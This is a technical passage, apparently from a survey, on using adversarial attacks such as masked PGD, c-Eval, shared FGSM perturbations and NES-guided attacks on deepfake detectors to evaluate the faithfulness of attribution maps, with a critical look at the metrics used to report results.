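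On ResNet-50 and the whole ImageNet validation set, this cut the norm of the PGD perturbation by an average of 56.5 per cent, while the paper's "fooling confidence" stayed at 99.99 per cent. The perturbation is also much harder to see in the sample images, which use an $L_\infty$ norm of 12/255.

The explanation may not be the only reason the perturbation's norm fell. Ordinary PGD doesn't penalize the size of the perturbation within its budget, so a flat map with the same value below 1 at every pixel would also have lowered it. The main paper doesn't report a run with a flat map, a random map or another explainer's map. Its result shows that an attack can work well while staying mostly inside the regions that CAMERAS marks, but not that these regions are better than others.

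A soft mask also makes explainers harder to compare because it depends on the map's values as well as their ranking. An explainer that gives half the image a value near 1 leaves the attack almost unrestricted there, whereas one with a single bright spot restricts it nearly everywhere. A hard mask lets the attack change the same number of pixels for every explainer.

Jalwana and colleagues also propose a pixel-by-pixel sanity test based on adversarial perturbations. Gradient-based attacks search for the smallest change with the largest effect on the prediction, so the effect of corrupting each pixel should correspond to the importance the explainer assigns it. The main paper states the principle, and the procedure is in the supplement.

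Steering an attack with an explanation map can come close to simply checking the map against the gradient. If the attack moves every pixel by the same $\epsilon$, the effect of pixel $i$ is roughly $\epsilon\,|\partial f/\partial x_i|$, so the test favors maps that show how sensitive the output is to each pixel rather than how much each pixel contributes to it.

### The smallest change inside and outside the marked set

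A masked attack with a fixed budget gives a yes or no for each image, and a badly chosen budget gives the same answer for every explainer. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, instead measure how large a change the attack needs. For any set of features $S$, they define

$$\epsilon^*_S(x) = \min_{\delta}\, \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{such that } \mathrm{label}(x+\delta) \neq \mathrm{label}(x) \text{ and } \delta_i = 0 \text{ for } i \notin S$$

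They use the $L_2$ norm ($p = 2$) in their experiments. If $S_r$ is the set of features that the explanation marks as relevant and $\overline{S_r}$ is everything else, the definition gives two scores:

- Robustness-$S_r$ is the smallest successful change inside the marked set. It should be low, because a small change to relevant features should be enough to flip the prediction.
- Robustness-$\overline{S_r}$ is the smallest successful change outside the marked set. It should be high, because the prediction should be hard to flip while the relevant features stay fixed.

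For a linear model, the smallest $L_2$ change within $S$ is the model's lead divided by the length of the weight vector restricted to $S$. In the earlier three-feature example, with weights of 3, 1 and 2 and a lead of 0.4, marking feature 1 gives an inside score of $0.4/3 = 0.13$ and an outside score of $0.4/\sqrt{1^2 + 2^2} = 0.18$. Feature 3 gets 0.20 and 0.13, and feature 2 gets 0.40 and 0.11. Both scores rank the features as the gradient does, so the test still measures sensitivity when a minimum distortion replaces the success rate.

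The two scores can conflict when features are redundant. In the earlier either-feature model, an explanation that marks only one of the two features gets the best possible outside score and the worst possible inside score. Reporting both scores is therefore better than averaging them.

Finding the exact minimum is intractable for modern networks. Hsieh and colleagues estimate it with PGD, using 100 steps of size 1.0 and a binary search over perturbation size. They keep the attack within the chosen set by resetting all other coordinates of the perturbation to zero at every step. PGD can miss the smallest change, so its estimates are upper bounds. A weak attack therefore makes an explanation look worse on the inside score and better on the outside score. Verification tools would give lower bounds, but Hsieh and colleagues consider these tools too slow and their bounds often too loose.

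To avoid relying on a single mask size, they mark the top 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 45 per cent of features, plot the average score against mask size and take the area under the curve (AUC). If the horizontal axis is in percentage points, it is 40 points wide, so an AUC of 88 corresponds to an average distortion of 2.2. The inside AUC depends most on the top of the ranking. In a linear model with weights of equal size, the smallest change inside the mask falls by two-thirds as the mask grows from 5 to 45 per cent of features, while the smallest change outside it rises by only about 30 per cent.

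Hsieh and colleagues averaged their results over 100 random examples each from MNIST (handwritten digits), ImageNet (photographs) and Yahoo! Answers (questions). The explainers included Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines; leave-one-out, which removes one feature at a time; BBMP, which searches for an image region that changes the prediction when perturbed; and a counterfactual method, which looks for a nearby input with a different label. Greedy-AS is their own explainer.

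| Explainer | Outside, MNIST (higher is better) | Inside, MNIST (lower is better) | Outside, ImageNet (higher is better) | Inside, ImageNet (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 98.01 | 82.81 | 31.62 | 43.97 |
| Expected Gradients | 93.24 | 91.05 | 26.88 | 48.82 |
| Gradient | 88.00 | 91.72 | 27.13 | 45.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 85.98 | 91.97 | 26.01 | 46.28 |
| BBMP | 78.58 | 176.61 | 21.56 | 158.01 |
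| SHAP | 75.48 | 101.49 | 18.25 | 60.02 |
| Leave-one-out | 74.14 | 104.38 | 22.29 | 58.46 |
| Counterfactual | 69.88 | 102.81 | 27.12 | 46.10 |
| Random ranking | 64.44 | 193.75 | 17.98 | 56.11 |

The plain gradient does well, which surprised Hsieh and colleagues because researchers usually treat it as only a baseline. They suggest that it benefits from not needing a reference value. A simpler possible reason, based on the linear model, is that the scores and the gradient both measure sensitivity.

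On ImageNet, SHAP, leave-one-out and BBMP have worse inside scores than the random ranking. BBMP's inside score is nearly three times the random ranking's, although its outside score is better than random. Its inside score may be so high because BBMP marks a compact region, while random pixels are spread over the whole image and include some to which the model is highly sensitive. An explanation that scores worse than random on this test may still contain information about the model.

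On Yahoo! Answers, where the explainers picked up to five keywords, the random ranking had a much worse inside score (7.64) than Greedy-AS (2.41) or the other methods in the main comparison (at most 4.04). The outside scores were much closer together, ranging from 1.71 for random to 2.13 for Greedy-AS.

### Greedy-AS, an explainer built for these scores

Greedy-AS searches directly for the set of at most $K$ features with the lowest inside score or the highest outside score. A simple search that starts with an empty set and keeps adding the single feature that improves the score most fails when features matter only in combination, because each looks useless on its own.

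Greedy-AS deals with such combinations by testing features in random groups. At each round it:

1. draws 5,000 random subsets of the features it hasn't chosen yet;
2. adds each subset to the features already chosen and estimates the score of the combined set with PGD;
3. fits a linear regression that predicts the score from which features were in the subset;
4. adds the 5 per cent of features with the best coefficients to the chosen set.

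The coefficients estimate each feature's Banzhaf value, which in cooperative game theory is the average amount a player adds to a random coalition. Features chosen in earlier rounds rank higher.

The random groups make a large difference. On MNIST, the simple greedy search had an inside AUC of 171.56, compared with 82.81 for Greedy-AS. On ImageNet, its AUC was 58.45, worse than the random ranking, although the search was designed to minimise this score. A single round of regression, without the repeated selection, came much closer to Greedy-AS, with 83.59 on MNIST and 47.07 on ImageNet.

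Greedy-AS, however, needs a lot of computation. At these settings, ranking 45 per cent of the features takes nine rounds and 45,000 attacks per image. Each attack has up to 100 steps, not counting the repeats for the binary search. On ImageNet, Hsieh and colleagues found no significant difference between the inside score of Greedy-AS and those of the gradient and the counterfactual method, which both need far less computation.

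Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that Greedy-AS was bound to do well on the scores it optimises, so they also ran insertion and deletion tests. With random replacement values, Greedy-AS had the best scores on MNIST. On ImageNet it had the best insertion score, but SHAP had a better deletion score (143.27 against 219.52, where lower is better).

These tests also show how much the choice of replacement value can matter. On MNIST, SHAP had the best deletion AUC, 66.36, when black replaced the deleted pixels. When white replaced them, it scored 647.68, worse than the 495.91 of a random ranking. Greedy-AS changed much less, from 252.44 with black to 223.99 with white. SHAP used black as its reference value, so the test with black pixels suited it. The main advantage of the robustness scores over deletion is that they need no replacement value.

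An attack also differs from deletion in that it can draw something new on the image. Some black pixels around a handwritten digit matter because turning them white would make a different digit. Which of these pixels Greedy-AS highlights depends on the target digit. When a targeted attack must turn a 7 into a 9, Greedy-AS highlights the upper left, where a stroke would close the loop. When the target is a 2, it highlights the lower right, where the 2 would have its base.

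### c-Eval

*c-Eval* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) had already proposed the outside half of this test, which holds the explanation's features fixed and measures the smallest change to the other features that flips the prediction. A higher value indicates a better explanation. If the attack found the true minimum, this value would be the radius within which the explanation's features are a sufficient set. In practice the attack may miss the minimum, so the value is an upper bound on that radius.

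An explainer could get a high c-Eval by marking a large part of the image, so Vu and colleagues compare only explanations of about the same size, usually 10 per cent of the features. Because some images are easier to attack than others, they divide each image's c-Eval by the smallest change that flips the prediction when nothing is frozen, and then combine the results.

They find the smallest change with a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which minimises the size of the perturbation plus a penalty that applies while the model keeps the original label. The optimiser works only on the pixels that are free to change. Their first idea was to block the gradient on the frozen pixels, but this can slow the attack considerably because explainers tend to select the pixels with the largest gradients. For larger experiments, they use one-step and iterated sign attacks that need less computation.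 These find larger perturbations, but in a test with 30 explanations, the sizes correlated strongly with those from the Carlini–Wagner attack.

Vu and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a Bernese mountain dog. The attack needs a change of 0.6297 to flip the label when LIME's explanation is frozen, and 0.6154 when a plain square in the middle of the picture is frozen instead. LIME does better by only 2.3 per cent, and by about 1 per cent with the sign attacks.

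Such small gaps are to be expected. Let $c(S)$ be the smallest $L_2$ change with $S$ frozen and $c(\overline{S})$ the smallest with everything else frozen. In a linear model, as long as the nearest rival class stays the same,

$$\frac{1}{c(\emptyset)^2} = \frac{1}{c(S)^2} + \frac{1}{c(\overline{S})^2}$$

If the marked features hold a share $r$ of the squared length of the gradient, freezing them (the outside test) multiplies the smallest successful change by $1/\sqrt{1-r}$, while attacking only those features (the inside test) multiplies it by $1/\sqrt{r}$. If one explanation captures 10 per cent of the squared gradient and another captures 20 per cent, the second scores 6 per cent better on the outside test and 29 per cent better on the inside test. The inside test therefore separates explainers much more clearly when masks are small.

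Vu and colleagues report that this relation nearly holds for many images on Inception-v3, VGG19 and ResNet50, which they take as a sign that the decision surfaces are nearly flat around those images. If the relation held exactly, the inside and outside scores would always agree on which of two explanations was better. In the experiments by Hsieh and colleagues, BBMP did better than SHAP on the outside score but much worse on the inside score, on both image datasets. Averaging over images could produce some of this disagreement, but the disagreement is still a good reason not to infer one score from the other.

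Vu and colleagues ran c-Eval with eight explainers on 1,000 MNIST images, and also ran it on 700 images from Caltech101 (photographs in about a hundred object categories) and 500 from CIFAR-10. SHAP scored exceptionally well on all three datasets. In one picture of a 4, it was the only explainer to mark the black gap at the top of the digit. According to the paper, making those pixels white would change the prediction to 0.

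This result is hard to reconcile with that of Hsieh and colleagues, who found that SHAP had a lower outside score than the gradient on MNIST and scored barely higher than a random ranking on ImageNet. Both groups measured the smallest $L_2$ change outside the marked set, but they used different models and attacks, and c-Eval used one explanation size at a time instead of a range. On Caltech101, Vu and colleagues also added up the pixel scores within image segments before choosing the marked set. Neither study varied these choices one at a time, so the two studies don't show which choice changed SHAP's score. SHAP's good result on the outside test is therefore evidence only about the set-up in which it was measured.

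c-Eval seems more reliable for tuning a single explainer. Vu and colleagues divided an image into 100 segments, ran LIME with 100, 1,000, 4,000 and 10,000 samples, and plotted c-Eval against the number of segments marked. More samples gave better explanations, but 10,000 were little better than 4,000.

Minimum distortion also works on models that resist small perturbations, where an attack with a fixed budget might almost never succeed. Vu and colleagues trained three digit classifiers, two of them on adversarial examples, and found a successful perturbation for each of 4,000 images. The c-Eval scores on the ordinary model correlated with those on each of the other two at about 0.76.

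### One perturbation for all explainers

The designs described so far run a separate attack for each explainer, so a score depends on both the explanation and how well the search for an attack went. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper, 2024) instead runs one attack per image and uses the same perturbation to test every explainer.

They begin with FGSM, the one-step attack, on all pixels at once. It moves every value in the image up or down by 1/255, the smallest change that an ordinary image file can store. The experimenter then undoes the perturbation, starting with the pixels that the explanation ranks highest. After restoring the top $k$ pixels, the image is

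$$x^{(k)} = x + (1 - m_k) \odot \delta, \qquad \delta = \tfrac{1}{255}\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, c)\big)$$

where $m_k$ is 1 for the restored pixels and 0 for the others. The experimenter plots the probability of the original class against the share of pixels restored and computes the AUC. If the explanation has found the pixels that matter, the probability recovers early and the AUC is high.

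The attack here does not use the explanation, so its success rate does not measure the quality of the explainer. Nieradzik and colleagues suggest skipping images on which the attack fails, because an image is usable only if the attack succeeds. On ChestX-ray8, a set of chest X-rays, FGSM succeeded on 95.80 per cent of the images and PGD on all of them. Repeating all the experiments with PGD did not change the ranking of the explainers.

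The tiny perturbation is meant to keep the images close to those the model saw in training. Nieradzik and colleagues point out that deletion with black pixels can be seen as an $L_\infty$ attack with a budget of 255/255 that pushes every pixel downwards. Their own test changes the image about as much as a one-step increase in brightness. In their test, the probability rose or stayed level, as expected, at 96.7 per cent of the steps, while deletion and insertion moved in the expected direction at 65 to 67 per cent. But this doesn't show that the test can distinguish good explanations from bad ones. FGSM moves every pixel in a harmful direction, so undoing the change to almost any pixel should help a little, even in random order.

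The experiments used five convolutional networks on each of three datasets, ImageNet, Oxford-IIIT Pet and ChestX-ray8. The 16 attribution maps came from 14 explainers and two baselines that should always do worse than the explainers. The baselines were Uniform, which gives every pixel a random score, and Canny, an edge detector that uses only the image.

| Test | Combinations with Uniform last | Combinations with Canny second-last | Average Kendall's $\tau$ |
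|---|---|---|---|
| Shared perturbation | 15 | 15 | 0.466 |
| Insertion into a blurred image | 12 | 12 | 0.432 |
| Insertion into a black image | 11 | 4 | 0.353 |
| Deletion | 2 | 3 | 0.236 |

The baseline results are strong evidence against the deletion metric. Averaged over all combinations, the random map had a better deletion score than eight of the 14 real explainers, including Grad-CAM. The new test ranked both baselines correctly every time.

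Kendall's $\tau$ measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the number of all pairs. Here it compares how the explainers rank on different combinations of dataset and network. The average of 0.466 is the highest of the four tests, but the baselines may inflate it. Sixteen maps make 120 pairs, and 29 of these include a baseline. Since the baselines always finished in the same two places, those 29 pairs agree in every comparison. If the reported figure covers all 16 maps, removing the baselines lowers the average to about 0.30. The small lead over insertion into a blurred image might be due entirely to the baselines.

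When Nieradzik and colleagues averaged scores over the networks, SmoothGrad came first on all three datasets and the plain gradient came second. Overall, SmoothGrad scored 0.562 and the plain gradient scored 0.544. Grad-CAM++, the best of the other methods, scored 0.496, and the random map scored 0.281. The researchers conclude that SmoothGrad is the best attribution map currently available.

That conclusion goes too far. For such a small perturbation, restoring pixel $i$ reduces the loss by about $|\partial J/\partial x_i|/255$, so the ideal ranking is close to a ranking by absolute gradient. The test was therefore likely to favour the gradient and closely related methods. When pixels were inserted into a blurred image, the gradient had the lowest average score of all 14 explainers. The result is better read as evidence that SmoothGrad is a good guide to local sensitivity, at least for convolutional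 networks.

Nieradzik and colleagues also used the metric to choose how much noise SmoothGrad adds to the image. For one image, noise levels of 0.01, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 gave scores of 0.57, 0.42, 0.46 and 0.44. The lowest level scored best and also produced the most convincing picture, whereas the highest level scored best on deletion. However, agreement with visual judgment is weak evidence that a metric measures faithfulness, and with so little noise, SmoothGrad is nearly the same as the plain gradient.

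*Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* mentions a limitation for classes that depend on an object being absent. An image of such a class has no region to attack and no salient pixels, so both the explanation and the test would fail. An attack can sometimes reveal that something missing is important, as the black pixels around the MNIST digits show, but drawing a new stroke takes a much larger change than 1/255.

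### Choosing a design

The amount of computation depends mainly on how often the experimenter has to run the attack. One masked attack with a step budget of 100 needs up to 100 gradient computations. A robustness score with nine mask sizes and, say, ten rounds of binary search needs up to 9,000 for each explainer and image, and twice that for both directions. The shared perturbation needs one gradient computation per image, regardless of the number of explainers, plus one forward pass for each point on each explainer's curve.

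With their usual budgets and norms, all these designs measure either sensitivity or how much holding features fixed protects the model. The compute figures in the table exclude the computation needed to produce the explanations.

| Design | Claim it suits | Result in the explanation's favour | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked PGD with a hard mask | Small changes to the marked features are enough to flip the prediction | Higher success than the random control | One attack per explainer and mask size |
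| PGD with a soft penalty | An attack can stay mostly within the salient regions | A smaller perturbation than with a flat or random map, at equal success | One attack per explainer, plus trial runs to set $\beta$ |
| Robustness-$S_r$ | The model is highly sensitive to the marked features | Lower AUC than the random control | Up to 9,000 gradient computations per explainer |
| Robustness-$\overline{S_r}$ | Holding the marked features fixed protects the prediction against nearby changes | Higher AUC than the random control | Up to 9,000 gradient computations per explainer |
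| c-Eval | The same protection, for explanations of one size | A higher value than a random or dummy set of equal size | One minimum-distortion attack per explainer, plus one with nothing frozen |
| Shared perturbation | The ranking starts with the pixels that do most of the damage in one small attack | Higher AUC than the baseline maps | One gradient in total, plus one forward pass per point on each curve |

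## Reading attack success rate, steps to success and residual accuracy

After running a guided attack, the experimenter knows three things about each input: whether the model classified it correctly before the attack, whether the label flipped, and how many steps the flip took. Published evaluations reduce these results to a few averages, and the choice of average can change which explainer ranks best. Two evaluations of explainers for deepfake detectors illustrate most of the difficulties in interpreting these averages. A deepfake is an image or video in which software has replaced or altered someone's face, and a detector is a classifier that labels a face "real" or "fake".

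### Two evaluations on deepfake detectors

Gowrisankar and Thing (2023), in *An adversarial attack approach for eXplainable AI evaluation on deepfake detection models*, used attacks because the deletion test gave strange results. They replaced the top 15 per cent of pixels in fake faces with black, random or blurred values. XceptionNet, one of their two detectors, then recognised more of the fakes than before, whichever explainer had ranked the pixels. They also tried the reverse on another dataset, Celeb-DF, starting with completely blurred fakes, of which the detector recognised 74.82 per cent. Restoring the top 15 per cent of pixels should have raised this figure, but with two of the explainers it fell to about 21 per cent. They attribute these results to pixel replacement distorting the facial artefacts that detectors rely on.

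Their own test pairs a frame from a real video with the matching frame from a fake version of it. The explainer shows which part of the real frame led the detector to classify it as real, and the attack changes the same part of the fake frame. If the detector relies mainly on the left eye to classify the real face as real, changing the fake's left eye should help the fake pass as real.

In *Towards Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods for Deepfake Detection*, Tsigos, Apostolidis and colleagues (2024) explain the detector's decision on the fake image and attack that same image. They argue that users mainly want to know why a detector flagged something as fake. Their test also works on datasets without real counterparts to the fake images.

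The 2024 design is an ordinary masked attack, since the explanation and the attack concern the same prediction. In the 2023 design, an attack can fail even if the explanation of the real frame is perfectly faithful, because the detector may rely on a different region when it classifies the fake.

### The attack step by step

Both evaluations follow the same procedure:

1. An algorithm called SLIC divides the image into segments, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. Gowrisankar and Thing use 100 segments, so each holds about 655 of the image's 65,536 pixels. Tsigos and colleagues use 50.
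2. Each segment gets a score, usually the average of the explanation's values over its pixels.
3. The attack selects the highest-scoring segments. Gowrisankar and Thing attack only the top one, while Tsigos and colleagues attack the top one, two or three.
4. The attack estimates which way to move each pixel in those segments and moves it by 1/255.
5. It repeats the fourth step until the detector answers "real" or it has used up 50 iterations.

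Averaging scores over segments can change what an explanation highlights. Suppose one 200-pixel segment has 20 pixels that score 1 and 180 that score 0, and another has 200 pixels that all score 0.2. The first contains the 20 most important pixels in the image, but its average is 0.1, so the attack targets the second.

LIME avoids this problem in the 2024 evaluation. It scores segments rather than pixels, and Tsigos and colleagues give it the same SLIC segments that the attack uses, so they can take its top segments directly. The other explainers produce their maps without these segments, so the maps must then be averaged over them. Some of LIME's advantage may therefore come from sharing its segments with the attack. An experimenter could check this by having SHAP score the same segments.

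The fourth step uses Natural Evolution Strategies (NES), a method that estimates a gradient from the model's outputs alone. It draws random noise patterns $u_1, \dots, u_n$, adds a tiny amount of each to the image, subtracts the same amount, and compares the two outputs:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[F(x+\sigma u_j) - F(x-\sigma u_j)\big]\,u_j$$

Here $F$ is the probability of "real" and $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. A pattern gets a positive weight in the sum if adding it makes the image look more real to the detector than subtracting it does. The average over many patterns approaches the true gradient. To confine the attack to the chosen segments, the experimenter sets the noise to zero everywhere else. Such methods are appealing because estimating the gradient pixel by pixel would take roughly half a million queries for an image of moderate size, as *Parsimonious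 Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (Moon, An and Song, 2019) explains.

The estimates are noisy, however. Gowrisankar and Thing used 80 noise patterns per iteration for XceptionNet and 20 for MesoNet, their other detector. By a rough calculation, if the gradient is spread evenly over a segment of 655 colour pixels, a step with 80 patterns makes about a sixth of the progress of a step with the exact gradient, and a step with 20 makes about a twelfth. A failure after 50 iterations may therefore be due more to the search than to the segment. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) recommends checking that attacks have converged and, if they use random starting points, repeating them several times on each input. The same precautions make sense for NES, which is random at every step.

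Anyone reproducing these tests should also check how the code enforces the perturbation budget. Both papers give a maximum distortion of 16/255, but their printed algorithms apply this limit to each step of 1/255, where it has no effect, so a pixel could move by 50/255 over 50 iterations. The code may well limit the total change, as PGD does. The 2024 algorithm also has a sign error that would make every gradient estimate zero. The correct version appears in *Improving the Perturbation-Based Explanation of Deepfake Detectors Through the Use of Adversarially-Generated Samples* (Tsigos, Apostolidis and Mezaris, 2025), which also uses the attack to help produce the explanations.

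### Success rate and residual accuracy

Suppose the test set has $N$ inputs, the model classifies $C$ of them correctly before the attack, and the attack flips $F$ of those. The three measures then have different denominators:

| Measure | Calculation | Inputs it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | $F/C$ | Those the model classified correctly |
| Residual accuracy | Correct predictions after the attack, divided by $N$ | The whole test set |
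| Steps to success | A step count for each flip | The $F$ flipped inputs, with only a lower bound for the other $C-F$ |

If the inputs that the model got wrong at first stay wrong, residual accuracy follows from the success rate:

$$\text{residual accuracy} = \frac{C-F}{N} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{success rate})$$

Clean accuracy, $C/N$, is the accuracy before the attack. The condition holds in the deepfake evaluations because the attack checks the label before its first step and returns the image unchanged if the detector already classifies a fake as "real".

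Tsigos and colleagues tested 1,270 images of each type of fake in the FaceForensics++ dataset. On DeepFakes (DF), which are made by swapping faces with a neural network, the detector's accuracy fell from 0.978 on clean images to 0.245 after attacks on LIME's top three segments. The detector therefore recognised about 1,242 fakes before the attack and 311 afterwards. The attack flipped about 931 of the 1,242, a success rate of $1 - 0.245/0.978$, or about 75 per cent.

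Success rate and residual accuracy always rank explainers the same way when the explainers are tested on the same model and images, but the rankings may differ across models or datasets. Gowrisankar and Thing used a separate version of MesoNet for each type of fake, and the versions had very different clean accuracies. On Face2Face (F2F) fakes, which transfer one person's expressions to another, attacks guided by LIME reduced accuracy from 53.21 to 19.92 per cent. On FaceSwap (FS) fakes, attacks guided by RISE reduced it from 83.49 to 20.71 per cent. LIME therefore ranks slightly ahead of RISE on residual accuracy but behind it on success rate, at 63 per cent against 75 per cent, because the F2F detector missed nearly half of the fakes even before the attack.

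Some papers report the fall in accuracy in percentage points instead. Amich and Eshete (2021), in *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, list an "aggregate evasion accuracy" of 89.95 per cent for a malware detector whose accuracy fell from 96 to 6.05 per cent. Elsewhere they give the same drop as 94 per cent, measured relative to the detector's clean accuracy. Gao and colleagues use all tested images as the denominator. Papers also differ in what counts as a success. *Back in Black* (2021) sorts black-box attacks by whether success requires misclassification, staying within a query budget, staying within a perturbation budget, or some combination of these. A success rate is hard to interpret unless the paper states both its denominator and its conditions for success.

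The formula for residual accuracy fails if the attack also changes inputs that the model got wrong, since the model may then get some of them right. Suppose clean accuracy is 80 per cent, and the attack flips half of the correct predictions and corrects a quarter of the wrong ones. Residual accuracy is then $0.4 + 0.05 = 0.45$, and the formula gives a success rate of 44 per cent instead of 50. The accuracy gains in Gowrisankar and Thing's deletion test must have come from such corrections. The simplest remedy is to attack only inputs that the model classifies correctly.

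Small differences in these measures may mean very little. On MesoNet's DF fakes, Gowrisankar and Thing call XRAI the most faithful explainer, which adds up Integrated Gradients over regions. They compare it with SOBOL, which estimates how much each region contributes to the variation in the output under random blurring. XRAI's residual accuracy was 5.5 per cent and SOBOL's was 5.64 per cent, a difference of two images out of 1,400.

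### How the ranking changes with the attacked region

The ranking of explainers can depend on how many segments the attack changes. Here are the results of Tsigos and colleagues for DF fakes, with success rates calculated from the residual accuracies:

| Explainer | Residual accuracy, 1 segment | 2 segments | 3 segments | Success rate, 1 segment | 2 segments | 3 segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
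| LIME | 0.735 | 0.440 | 0.245 | 25% | 55% | 75% |
| SOBOL | 0.750 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 23% | 40% | 50% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.781 | 0.644 | 0.571 | 20% | 34% | 42% |
| SHAP | 0.813 | 0.609 | 0.450 | 17% | 38% | 54% |
| RISE | 0.877 | 0.766 | 0.686 | 10% | 22% | 30% |

Grad-CAM++ does better than SHAP when the attack changes one segment but clearly worse when it changes three. SHAP also overtakes SOBOL, moving from fourth place to second. On FS fakes, SHAP moves from third place to first, with a residual accuracy of 0.543 against 0.559 for LIME.

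Only the explainer's first choice matters when an attack targets one segment, but if it targets three, an explainer does better when its second and third choices add something the first did not. An evaluation that attacks only the top segment, as Gowrisankar and Thing's does, can't detect whether later choices add anything. It is safer to plot success against the number of segments attacked and to choose in advance which point on the curve, or what area under it, will decide the ranking.

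Tsigos and colleagues also compared the two designs directly, using the same detector and images. For DF fakes, the residual accuracies were:

| Explainer | Explaining the fake image itself | Explaining its real counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.101 | 0.367 |
| SHAP | 0.177 | 0.247 |
| SOBOL | 0.335 | 0.222 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.462 | 0.329 |
| RISE | 0.538 | 0.285 |

LIME ranks first in one design and last in the other. Tsigos and colleagues reasonably attribute this to the designs evaluating explanations of different predictions. But oddly, for Grad-CAM++ and RISE, explanations of the real image guided more successful attacks on the fake than explanations of the fake itself, on all four types of fake. Perhaps the regions that make a real face look real are good places to add signs of realness to a fake, even if they had little to do with the detector's original "fake" classification.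 In that case, a high success rate in the 2023 design is weak evidence that an explanation of either image is faithful.

The comparison used fewer images than the main experiment. Tsigos and colleagues describe the sample as 150 images per type, though the published figures fit counts of 158, 148, 147 and 147, which add up to 600. For the 2024 design, all five residual accuracies on DF fakes are well below those in the main experiment after three segments. LIME's, for example, is 0.101 instead of 0.245. On NeuralTextures fakes, which alter the expressions around the mouth, all five are higher. Tsigos and colleagues don't explain these differences or say how many segments the attack changed in this comparison.

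Image size can also affect the results. When Gowrisankar and Thing enlarged the images for XceptionNet from 256 by 256 to 299 by 299 pixels, clean accuracy on DF fakes rose from 84 to 94.2 per cent, and the success rate with Grad-CAM fell from 62 to 32 per cent. Grad-CAM still came first, but XRAI dropped from third place to last.

### The sufficiency score

A flip is a yes-or-no result, so Tsigos and colleagues also measure how far the detector's output falls after the attack. They call this sufficiency, and higher values are better. Despite the name, the score is closer to the comprehensiveness measure described earlier, because the attack changes the marked segments and leaves the rest alone. A high score therefore doesn't show that the marked segments are sufficient.

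The score should be useful when few attacks succeed, because it also counts partial progress. In this evaluation, it adds little information beyond the success rate. The two measures rank the five explainers identically in seven of the twelve combinations of fake type and number of segments. In each of the other five combinations, only one pair of neighbouring explainers swaps places.

This is partly because the attack stops as soon as the label flips, so it doesn't show how much further the output could have fallen. Suppose two attacks each take the probability of "fake" from 0.99 to 0.49 and stop. Both score 0.50, even if one could have pushed the probability down to 0.05 and the other had reached its limit. To measure the largest possible drop, the experimenter has to continue the attack for a fixed number of steps after the flip.

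The drop in probability also understates an attack's progress when the detector is very confident. In a two-class model, the probability depends on the lead of one class's raw score over the other's. Reducing that lead from 10 to 5 lowers the probability by only 0.007, from 0.99995 to 0.993, while reducing it from 2 to 0 lowers the probability by 0.38. The first attack reduces the lead by more but causes a much smaller drop in probability. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) reports that this kind of saturation distorts the deletion metric on deepfake detectors, and replaces the size of the drop with a measure based on ranking the regions. In a guided attack, the experimenter can avoid most of the problem by reporting the change in the lead.

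### What counts as a step

The number of steps to success measures how quickly an attack guided by an explanation flips the prediction, so it can separate explainers with equal success rates. Neither deepfake evaluation reports it. Gowrisankar and Thing's 2023 text has a table described as the average number of seconds per attack, but its cells repeat the accuracy figures, including the percentage signs.

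A step can be an iteration, a query or a changed feature, and these units are not interchangeable. One PGD iteration takes one gradient computation, while one NES iteration with $n$ noise patterns takes $2n$ queries, plus one to check the label. By that count, Tsigos and colleagues, who use 40 patterns, need 81 queries per iteration and up to 4,050 for an attack of up to 50 iterations. For Gowrisankar and Thing, the same 50 iterations take at most 2,050 queries on MesoNet and 8,050 on XceptionNet. An attack that took "20 steps" on each model would therefore have used about four times as many queries on XceptionNet as on MesoNet.

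The number of iterations also depends on the step size. Halving the step size roughly doubles it, so every explainer in a comparison needs the same step size as well as the same budget.

It is natural to count steps in changed features when an attack alters one feature at a time, as JSMA does, or as an attack does when it adds API calls to a malware sample. Like an $L_0$ distance, this count measures how much of the input the attack had to change, but it is a poor measure of computation. It is useless for a masked attack that moves every pixel in the mask at every step, because the count is the same from the first step to the last.

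The experimenter must also decide whether to count the queries used to produce the explanation. In the 2024 evaluation, LIME used 2,000 perturbed copies of each image and RISE used 4,000 masks, about as many queries as an entire attack. Someone testing whether explanations make attacks more efficient should count them. In a test of faithfulness, it makes more sense to report them separately, because an explanation can be faithful even if it takes many queries to produce.

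### Steps to success when some attacks fail

Failed attacks have no steps to success, so papers often average over the successes alone. This can make the worse explainer look better. Suppose an experimenter attacks ten inputs with a budget of 100 steps. Explainer A succeeds after 10, 10, 20, 20, 40, 40, 60 and 80 steps and fails twice. Explainer B succeeds after 10, 10, 20 and 20 steps and fails six times. Averaged over successes, A needs 35 steps and B only 15, so B looks more than twice as fast. But B was never ahead at any point:

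| Steps allowed | A's successes | B's successes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 | 4 | 4 |
| 40 | 6 | 4 |
| 60 | 7 | 4 |
| 80 | 8 | 4 |
| 100 | 8 | 4 |

A's average is higher only because it includes inputs that B never flipped. If A flipped one of its two remaining inputs after 90 steps, its average would worsen from 35 to 41.

Counting each failure as 100 steps gives averages of 48 for A and 66 for B, which puts A ahead. *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) does this in its supplement, counting each failed attack as 10,000 queries, the full budget. Its main results average over successes only. *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (2020) reports both averages and considers the one over successes more useful because it shows how many queries it takes to fool the model on an input. The average over successes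 may be useful to an attacker, but it is a poor basis for comparing explainers that succeed on different inputs.

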